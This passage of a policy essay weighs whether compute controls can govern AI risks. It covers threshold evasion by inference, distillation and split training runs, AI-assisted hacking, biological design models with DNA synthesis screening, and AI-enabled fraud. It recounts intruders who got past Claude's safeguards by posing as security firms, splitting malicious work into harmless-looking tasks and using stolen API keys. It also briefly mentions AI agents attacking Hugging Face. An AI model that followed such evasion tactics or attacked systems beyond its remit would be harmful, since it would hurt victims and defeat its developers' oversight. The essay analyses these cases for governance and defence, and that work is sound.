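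A user can also get more capability from a trained model by having it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by the philosopher Toby Ord to argue that the scale of initial training now explains less of AI progress than it once did. In one of its examples, a method that combines many attempts enabled a four-billion-parameter model to match larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that compensates with more inference. It also finds that no existing threshold regime imposes any duty on inference.

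Inference also uses chips, so a developer that relies on it is not always harder to detect. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8×10^11 FLOP for the model in the example. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take 8×10^18 FLOP, or less than six chip-hours at the same effective speed, which nobody could detect. Running millions of such jobs would require a large cluster, and Sastry and colleagues point out that governments could still identify who has the most capacity for inference. But a popular chatbot also uses a vast amount of inference, so the quantity of compute is a much weaker sign of danger here, and officials again have to ask what people are using the compute for.

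In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. Training a small model with 3×10^10 parameters on 5×10^12 tokens would take 9×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated those tokens, that would take another 4×10^24 FLOP, and the total would still be below the threshold. But somebody has to train the large model first, and that developer can limit who collects its answers in bulk unless the model is open-weight.

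The remaining option is to split a run among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates developers who keep every cluster below the size at which any existing proposal would require registration. The hardware would cost them

- $1.6 million to reach 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some researchers have proposed for an international agreement;
- $31 million to reach the EU's 10^25;
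- $3.8 billion to reach California's 10^26.

The last figure assumes 4,706 sites with 16 H100 chips each, about 75,000 chips in all. Slow connections between sites waste much of the computation, so the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP at a single site. A wealthy company or a state could afford to evade the EU threshold this way, but evading California's would be a major industrial project that chip sellers could hardly overlook. Both laws still apply to a split run, but splitting makes the run harder to discover, which matters mainly if the developer intends to lie.

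### Staying ahead and staying safe

Sastry and colleagues argue that even as the cost of a given capability falls, the companies with the most chips can use the same better algorithms to train still more capable models. As long as additional compute keeps improving models, a small number of developers will build the most capable ones, and governments can find those developers by monitoring compute. The five largest owners hold a growing share of the world's chips, which is consistent with this argument.

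The reply works well for the balance of power, which depends on who is ahead, but not for a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. If a model can help a terrorist cause a pandemic, it can still do so after better models appear, and each year more people can afford to train one like it. A specialised biological model might reach that level with far less compute to begin with.

The faster algorithms improve, the less time a threshold gives to prepare for such a danger. Suppose the dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and a criminal group can afford 10^24. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the group has to wait a little over six years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the wait is about 20 months. Whether 20 months is enough depends on the defences needed.

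Nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four specify thresholds, and the level at which they would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

The two purposes also require a threshold to move in opposite directions. It has to rise to keep singling out the leading developers as they use more compute, but fall to guard against a fixed danger as algorithms improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays advice to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act partly solves the problem, because evaluations or a decision by the Commission can bring a model under the stricter rules regardless of the compute threshold (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Caputo doubts that the Commission can examine every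 candidate, and expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the law's wording suggests. The Commission's 36 evaluators would also have to find out that a model below the threshold exists before they could examine it.

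## Using AI to search software for security flaws

Software companies and intruders can both use a finished AI model to look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that can let an intruder in. The companies want to repair the flaws, and the intruders want to use them to break in. This case fails the first condition because neither the computation nor the amount of it shows whether anyone is doing harm. Officials can treat a very large training run as a risk without knowing what the developer plans to do with the model, but they cannot treat a search for vulnerabilities that way.

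### The same search for either purpose

The Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, is open source, so anyone can download and read its code. Suppose one of its maintainers and a foreign spy each ask the same AI model to examine the same file. The model looks for likely mistakes and may write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to confirm that the flaw is real. The chips do the same work for both people, but afterward the maintainer repairs the flaw, while the spy keeps the exploit.

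Legitimate searches can be very productive, and their results would also be useful to criminals. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

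Searching a running system for flaws raises the same problem. In penetration testing, companies pay security firms to break into their networks and show what an intruder could reach. Anthropic classes this as high-risk work in its rules for its AI model Claude Fable 5, and says that whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. Anthropic refuses some other requests, such as writing ransomware, no matter who makes them, because they would help attackers far more than defenders. It can apply that rule because it can read the requests. A chip maker cannot read them, and malice usually lies in what someone does with a result anyway, as Aarne and Petrie argue.

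### Who could know about authorisation

The chip maker knows who bought the chips, perhaps years before the search took place, but it has no record of who had permission to test a particular network.

How much a cloud provider knows about an intruder depends on how the intruder uses AI. If the intruder uses Claude or ChatGPT, the provider's customer is Anthropic or OpenAI, and the intruder's requests run on the same chips as many other people's. Verifying the customer's identity would therefore tell the provider nothing about the intruder. If the intruder instead rents chips to run an open-weight model, the provider has its usual customer records, but these do not show whether the target company has agreed to a test.

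The model developer can read requests, compare them with the account's history and ask for evidence that the user has permission to test the software. However, users can lie or divide a suspicious job into innocent-looking parts.

Only the owner of the target system knows for certain whom it has authorised. But the owner sees only what reaches its own machines, so it cannot detect someone studying a downloaded copy of its software, and it may not notice an intrusion. Knowing a person's identity is not enough to establish whether their work is authorised. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reporting flaws, from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

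### Documented intrusions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless in isolation, but the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025.

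Someone watching only the chips would probably have missed it. At its peak the group made several requests per second. Suppose it made five, each involving 4,000 tokens, to a model with 400 billion parameters. At 8×10^11 FLOP per token and an effective 4×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, as in the earlier example, the group would have occupied

> (5 × 4,000 × 8×10^11) ÷ (4×10^14) = 40 chips

That is a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses, and other customers' requests would have been running on the same hardware.

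Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives five of the main ones.

| Group | Scale | Detail relevant to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe; over 300,000 national identity records stolen from a North African government authority | Automated routines did much of the work |
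| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider; data on about 200 organisations taken through another company | Attackers used one victim's stolen access to Claude for about three weeks |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted; several unknown flaws found in a major security product | Searches continued while the members were away |
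| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | The group switched to its victims' AI accounts as it obtained them |
| One French-speaking activist, in spring 2026 | About 140,000 records taken from a political campaign platform, including people's opinions | The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access |

Anthropic's threat intelligence team identified these operations. Most of the evidence it describes is the groups' requests to Claude and details of their tools, servers and victims. The team could not have learned any of this from the number of chips in use.

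Stolen access is a particular problem for governance that relies on customer records. Programs usually connect to a hosted model with an API key, which works like a password. An intruder who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense. The activity appears under the owner's name, so even a cloud provider or developer with flawless identity checks would suspect the wrong person.

Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and readers cannot tell from its account of the intruders it caught how many it missed. Victims sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

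### Would a long search stand out?

A search that runs day and night uses a lot of inference. Goemans and colleagues accept that a cloud provider could, in principle, detect misuse from unusual computing patterns if the task is prone to misuse and benefits greatly from extra inference, and they give the search for software flaws as an example. The group with the two undergraduates looks like a good candidate for this kind of detection, since in one month one of its continuous searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown.

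In the same June 2026 paper, however, they doubt that such a search uses enough inference to stand out, or that it will continue to. Their doubt is reasonable because defenders also use AI to search code for flaws. OpenAI offers customers a tool that scans their code continuously, and Google has promoted a cheap model for scanning large collections of code repeatedly. A provider should therefore expect heavy, steady inference from a careful software company. As models become more efficient, an intruder will also need less compute for the same search.

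The problem is worse because intruders are rare. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are intruders, and an alarm for heavy inference flags 8 of the intruders and 5% of everyone else. The provider would have to investigate about 500 innocent customers to find the 8 intruders. It would also have to ask each flagged customer what the work was for, which the alarm was supposed to make unnecessary.

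Even for a company that can read the requests, the number of attack techniques an account uses is a weak guide to its risk. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk and found that it correlated only weakly (0.27) with the number of techniques used. The Chinese espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out for how it linked its techniques into a largely automated operation. The study counted techniques rather than chip-hours, so it does not rule out a link between computing use and risk, but it gives little reason to expect a strong one.

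Unusual compute use may still be helpful alongside other evidence. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a provider could inspect selected records when a spike in inference coincides with an automated warning about dangerous content, if the provider can protect privacy and the activity does not fit a verified user's legitimate work. Anthropic caught the espionage group in a similar way. The group's persistence mattered because Anthropic could also examine what the group was doing.

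The signal would be most useful against intruders who rent chips to run open-weight models, since no developer is reading their requests. Goemans and colleagues expect extra inference to narrow the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, which could make this approach more attractive. But a customer renting the few dozen chips needed for a large model looks like any small AI company, and intruders who own their chips have no cloud provider to notice them.

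### Restricted models and vetted users

Developers have instead focused on who may use their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to offer its security tools more widely to people who verified their identity. But in August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model after finding critical hacking abilities in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that when OpenAI released Astra more broadly in September, it made some of the model's security capabilities harder to access than others.

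These limits may have helped. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it reported in September, though the intruders did a lot of damage with its less capable models.

Anthropic and OpenAI now sort security professionals into tiers. The table shows their rules as of early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme.

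| Company | Tier | Who can apply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organisations, each reviewed in collaboration with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
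| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as code review and incident response |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced, authorised security assessments |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | Advanced research on flaws and exploits |

Under this approach, the answer to a request depends on who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The standard model refused an unvetted user but complied for a vetted one. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber would also try the demonstration against a live system.

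In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, vetting users improves the targetedness ratio. Suppose a filter refuses 90% of malicious requests and 60% of legitimate ones, and each refusal has the same effect. Its ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If vetting reduces the share of legitimate requests refused to 10%, but admits some criminals so that the filter stops only 80% of malicious requests, the ratio rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. A restriction on chips could not achieve this improvement without the same information about users.

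Vetting customers does not prove that a particular test is authorised. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI limits customers to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Both companies rely partly on the customer's word. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should keep an honest tester from straying into someone else's network, but it does little to stop a user who lies about the scope.

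Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves. One group that Anthropic disrupted had got past identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later use. Anthropic therefore imposes security requirements on approved customers, and from 15 December even its lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived API keys. It also requires most customers to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse after approving them.

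Restricting access hurts legitimate researchers whom the companies turn away or delay. In October Anthropic said it might refuse an organisation because a government could compel that organisation to hand over access, or because the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Individuals cannot apply for either company's penetration-testing tier. But access has widened quickly. Eight months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, an individual with a paid account could apply to use a later Mythos model for defensive work, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days.

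When vetting and filters fail, a developer can ban the account. Bans are quick and work across borders, but each applies only to one company's service, and banned users can return by buying stolen keys.

Prosecution could stop an intruder for longer. Anthropic notified the authorities about the 2025 espionage campaign, but its report mentions no arrests or charges, and people who work for a foreign state have little to fear from courts in the victims' countries. The condition about foreign actors therefore holds for this group. A control on chips would still have been a poor substitute, because the group shared hardware with Anthropic's other customers, and Anthropic could cut the group off by closing its accounts.

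## Biological data and models that design proteins or genomes

The data used in biological work may show that someone is handling a dangerous pathogen, whereas a search for software flaws looks the same whoever runs it. DNA is a chain of nucleotides, which biologists write using four letters, and proteins are chains of amino acids, which they write using twenty. Developers train AI models on these strings of letters much as they train language models on text. The trained models can predict how a protein behaves or propose new proteins and genomes.

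Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the genome model of the same name, describes the design of a virus genome with just 11 genes. The institute hopes future designs could help people use viruses that attack bacteria to treat infections. A malicious user might instead want help designing or modifying a pathogen or toxin.

### A detector on the chip

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor in their sealed chip could detect and block the processing of some particularly risky types of data, including biological data. They think relatively simple detectors might be enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that this check would protect privacy better than an outside inspection, since sensitive data would not have to leave the device.

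A detector would first have to identify the numbers reaching the chip as a biological sequence. Models convert the letters of a sequence into numbers in different ways, so the detector would have to be built to handle the conversion each model uses. It would then have to compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. A strict comparison would miss altered versions, while a loose one would stop work on harmless relatives of a pathogen. The detector would also have to check the chip's output, because a design model can produce something dangerous from a harmless request.

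Comparing strings with a list takes little computation. Judging an unfamiliar design is much harder, because the detector would have to predict what the molecule does, and the guard processor would be far weaker than the chip it guards. *Technical Options* says it would be useful if the guard could recheck one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. The simple detectors that Aarne and Petrie have in mind are therefore plausible for known threats but not for new ones.

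### Vaccine researchers need related data

Even a perfect detector would identify only what the data contains, and legitimate researchers use dangerous content too. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers trained 38 of them on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. The survey's categories include vaccine design and predicting how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus is. A health agency tracking a new strain, a vaccine company and someone hoping to make the virus worse could all start with related sequences.

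The detector therefore does not identify harm without context. It can detect that someone has certain data, and a government could require a licence to process that data. Such a rule works well for nerve agents but less well for influenza, which many researchers study for legitimate reasons.

A narrow rule would still leave most biologists unaffected. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that only 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, and known pathogens account for only some of those. But the few people affected would include those working on vaccines and surveillance, and delaying their work could increase the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Licences for approved laboratories would reduce these delays, but somebody would have to decide which laboratories to approve, and that requires context that a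 chip doesn't have.

### How much compute the models need

The rule of thumb for language models, six operations per parameter per token, also gives rough estimates for models of DNA and proteins. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. Its predecessor learned from over 300 billion nucleotides, according to Arc Institute's *Evo*, and Evo 2 from about 30 times as many, or 9 trillion. If each nucleotide counts as one token, training took about

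> 6 × (4×10^10) × (9×10^12) ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP

Small protein models need far less computing power to train. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that ESM2-150M, a protein model with 150 million parameters, took between 9×10^20 and 10^21 FLOP to train. The table compares several biological models with Grok 4. The last column assumes 100 H100 chips running at the same effective speed as in the earlier examples.

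| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Protein | about 10^21 | 7 hours |
| ProtBERT | Protein | 6×10^21 | 42 hours |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein | 6×10^23 | 174 days |
| Evo 2 | Genome | about 2.2×10^24 | 1.7 years |
| Grok 4 | General language model | about 5×10^26 | about 400 years |

A cloud provider would almost certainly notice the training of Evo 2, which used more than 2,000 chips for several months. Training ESM2-150M would take about 700 chip-hours, or roughly $3,900 at the 2024 cloud price, and many ordinary customers use that much.

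The compute gap between biological and general models may also be widening. Epoch AI found that, after a slowdown in 2021–22, the compute used to train the largest protein language models was growing about 3.7-fold a year (uncertainty range 2 to 6). For more specialised protein models, it was growing 2.2-fold a year. Training compute for leading general language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold raised to keep pace with them would move further above the biological models.

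Better designs reduce the compute needed as well. *dnaHNet* (2026) compares a new genomic model with the architecture behind Evo 2. It measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next part of a sequence better, and finds that perplexity falls roughly as

> perplexity ∝ compute^(−α)

where α is 0.06 for the new design and 0.04 for the old one. To reduce perplexity by 10%, a developer would need about 14 times as much compute with the old design, but only about 6 times as much with the new one. The tests stopped at 8×10^19 FLOP, so the advantage may not hold for much larger models.

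About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer trained an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips from their system. They accept that malicious actors could use these chips to fine-tune and run models, but consider this tolerable because such people would be unlikely to obtain the parameters of powerful models. That assumption is reasonable for closely guarded language models but poor for biological models. Developers released the parameters of 23% of the models in the survey, and people have downloaded Evo 2 from GitHub more than 88,000 times.

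Compute can still limit what a laboratory does with the largest models. *C3P* (2026), which introduces a model of gene regulation in bacteria, omits the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 from its comparison for lack of resources to run it. But Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data constrain progress in biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse.

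### The threshold of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made some allowance for the smaller scale of biological models. It set the reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of the general threshold.

Epoch AI found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the biological threshold sixfold and that more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. The threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and be covered by neither the biological nor the general threshold, because most of its data would be text. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations and included some biological databases, but its data was not primarily biological.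 ESM2-150M used only a hundredth of the compute that would have triggered a report.

The biological threshold ended when the order was revoked in January 2025. The general thresholds in the EU and California are higher than the compute used in even the largest biology-specific training runs. They do cover frontier language models, which can help with biology and operate specialised biological tools.

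Federal policy has since concentrated on laboratories and their suppliers. One new policy covers high-risk life sciences research and calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Another, issued in November, covers orders for synthetic DNA. Neither is a direct substitute for requiring model developers to report large training runs.

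### Guarding the datasets

If data are the main constraint, governments could consider guarding those instead. Some developers already leave dangerous material out of their training data. Evo 2 and the open-weight version of ESM3, a protein model, were trained without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Epoch AI warns that anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it on the missing kind of data and recover the capability. Leaving data out therefore helps only while the data are hard to find elsewhere.

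It is too late to restrict access to most biological sequences. Public databases hold billions of them, and 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey come with their training data. People have downloaded Evo 2's training dataset more than 48,000 times. If a government restricted that dataset now, it would mainly inconvenience researchers who don't already have a copy.

Controls are more likely to work for data that laboratories have not yet produced. Sequences are abundant, but detailed knowledge of what they do is much scarcer and often requires slow experiments. A government could require laboratories to keep the most sensitive new results in a restricted repository and let approved vaccine researchers apply for access. Repository staff could ask applicants about their projects, a check that a processor cannot perform. However, a single leak could make the control permanently ineffective.

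Chips might play a supporting role here. Aarne and Petrie describe a biological laboratory that analyses dangerous data and wants to assure outsiders that it is not using them to train powerful models. A guarded chip could verify this without revealing the research, provided the laboratory can also stop the data from leaving. This is much easier than policing every chip in the world, because the laboratory is known and wants to show that it is not training such models.

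### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it physical, which typically requires synthetic DNA or RNA. A user can order this from a company or print it in the laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

Since 2024 the US has required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders, but the original framework relied largely on the suppliers' own assurances. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.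 They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the duty applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money. A privately funded laboratory may buy from any supplier, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy.

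Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market. Support is broad. Biologists, national security experts, former White House officials and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter, published by GEN (2026) in June, calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

How much protection this provides depends on the suppliers that do not take part. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen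 would face none. Joshua and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

Studies have found gaps in screening software, and its makers then patched them. New designs are likely to test the software again, since a sequence from an AI model need not closely resemble any sequence on a screening list. For this reason, NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

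### Where to put the control

Synthesis screening, like a detector on a chip, has to recognise dangerous sequences, which is difficult. But the DNA supplier knows the customer and can ask what an order is for, so a vaccine laboratory can explain its order and still receive the DNA. The supplier can also notice someone who keeps submitting suspicious orders, whereas the owner of a guarded chip could probe the detector in private. And the supplier can screen the order whether the design came from a small model on a home computer, a large one in a data centre or a textbook.

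Screening also does well on Kraakman's tests for gatekeepers. The misconduct is serious, and lawsuits are a poor deterrent. Suppliers have too little incentive to screen voluntarily when competitors can undercut them. The law can reach the suppliers at modest cost. The weak point is again that wrongdoers have alternatives, especially suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) argues that American requirements could spread screening to other countries because foreign companies want access to the US market. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

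DNA synthesis is therefore the best of the three places to intervene, at least for harms that require someone to obtain synthetic DNA. Restrictions on new, sensitive data are a useful addition. General controls on compute rank last, because a threshold low enough to cover small biological models would also cover much ordinary computing.

The new American policy includes one control that resembles the proposal for chips. A benchtop synthesiser will have to reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. Aarne and Petrie also suggest building their guard processors into DNA synthesis equipment. The idea is more promising there than on AI chips, because a synthesiser only makes DNA or RNA, so a fault in its detector would not interrupt unrelated computing such as climate models or chatbots.

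## AI-assisted fraud against large numbers of people

A criminal who wants to cheat thousands of people needs a message, a way to reach them and a way to collect their money. AI can supply the message, along with fake photographs, cloned voices and videos of celebrities recommending an investment. There are many victims and the criminals are often abroad, so this case appears to meet two of the three conditions that favour acting on compute. It fails the condition about context, because writing a fraudulent email takes the same kind of computation as writing an honest one.

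### How much people lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $20.9 billion in losses reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The 22,364 complaints that mention AI involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

Fake investments caused $632 million of the AI-related losses. Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-assisted emails or calls that impersonated executives or colleagues, and families lost just over $5 million to callers who imitated a relative in distress.

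These figures are a rough guide to AI's role. The FBI points out that many victims never learn they were corresponding with a machine, so the true number is probably higher. But a complaint can mention AI even if the fraud would have succeeded without it.

Most victims also never complain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), people reported losing over $12 billion to fraud in 2024, but the true cost could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Reported losses rose to $15.9 billion in 2025. The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

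The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimates the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times what the FBI recorded. The AI estimate therefore depends on the assumption that victims of AI-enabled fraud report it about as often as other victims do.

Losses per victim vary widely. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who complained to the FTC about impostors in 2025 had lost nothing, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. Fraud.org's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026), which used a much smaller sample of 1,376 complaints, found a median loss of $2,060 for phishing and similar impersonation, and $30,000 for investment scams.

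Only the smaller losses fit the idea of diffuse harm. Someone who has lost $30,000 has good reason to sue but cannot identify or reach the culprit. Because investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses, this is the larger obstacle to conventional enforcement.

The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised criminals in Southeast Asia who use human trafficking victims as forced labour. Arresting the person who typed the messages may therefore punish another victim. The US has set up a strike force to pursue the leaders of these operations, and the FBI has also worked with Indian police against fraudulent call centres. That cooperation led to about 175 arrests in 2025. Americans filed more than 80,000 complaints that year about the types of fraud associated with such centres.

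Neither agency gives a prosecution rate for AI-assisted fraud or fraud in general. The FTC brought 40 civil actions over fraud and other deceptive practices in fiscal year 2025 and obtained $1.8 billion for consumers. It acknowledges that a lawsuit may not deter people who are already willing to commit crimes. Collecting evidence abroad can require a foreign court's help, and many countries refuse to enforce civil penalties. Shavell would expect penalties to deter poorly in these circumstances.

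### Spear phishing as an early test

In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell considered whether restrictions on AI could prevent automated spear phishing. Ordinary phishing sends the same deceptive message to many people, while spear phishing tailors the message to its target. An attacker might study an accountant's colleagues and then write as one of them to ask for a password. The labour this took used to limit how many people an attacker could target. As early as 2018, researchers built a system that wrote tailored phishing tweets much faster than a person could, and a small experiment found that people clicked on its links about as often as on those in human-written tweets.

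Anderljung and Hazell saw two problems with preventing a model from writing phishing emails. These emails can closely resemble marketing emails, so a filter would block legitimate work. A determined attacker could also fine-tune a model to remove the restriction.

They still thought some restrictions might be worthwhile. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log suspicious requests and investigate users who repeatedly produce text suited to phishing. It can also try to make AI-written text detectable. But an OpenAI classifier available at the time flagged only 26% of AI-written text, along with 9% of human text. Even a perfect classifier would also flag honest marketing emails written with AI.

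Anderljung and Hazell suggest that protecting recipients might be the most effective approach. An email service can check whether a message comes from an address that closely resembles one in the recipient's contact list, and this check works whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Spam filters are a similar defence, and they cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

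### How little compute a campaign needs

In principle, controls on chips might get around the problem of fine-tuned models, since even a modified model needs hardware. *Small models, big threats* tests this idea by estimating the compute needed for four kinds of campaign, each modelled on real events.

| Campaign | Model for the simulation | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails over 15–30 days |
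| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes | 75,000–150,000 images over 50–100 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate someone the victim knows | Each spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |
| Disinformation | Automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts over 15–30 days |

The study measured how much computation and memory traffic several openly available models needed to produce text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. It then used these measurements to simulate whole campaigns many times, varying the message lengths, image sizes and number of messages. It assumed language models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. It raised its upper estimates tenfold to allow for tasks it had left out, such as researching victims.

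Ten V100s could handle even the upper estimate for every campaign. A buyer could find that many on eBay for thousands of dollars. A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign.

The phishing estimate is easy to check with the rule of about two operations per parameter for each token. The largest simulated campaign involves 25,000 emails of 500 tokens, written by a model with 3×10^10 parameters:

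> 25,000 × 500 × 2 × (3×10^10) = 7.5×10^17 FLOP

At the effective speed used in earlier examples, one H100 could do this in about half an hour.

The study did not involve sending any messages, so it does not show that small models would succeed at these frauds. Its evidence on that point comes from other experiments. In one, people recognised AI-generated faces only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, a model with 7 billion parameters was as politically persuasive as many larger ones. The study also found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% on a set of standard tests had fallen roughly tenfold in a year, so a fraud that is too difficult for a small model today may soon be feasible.

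Lowering the legal thresholds would not help, because legitimate work uses similar amounts of compute. The study estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, a range that includes the largest phishing campaign. It also concludes that all five legitimate tasks it examined need more compute than any of the campaigns. That seems too strong, since its own figure for four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car is at most 10^17 FLOP, less than that phishing campaign. Even so, a threshold low enough to cover the campaigns would also cover some legitimate work.

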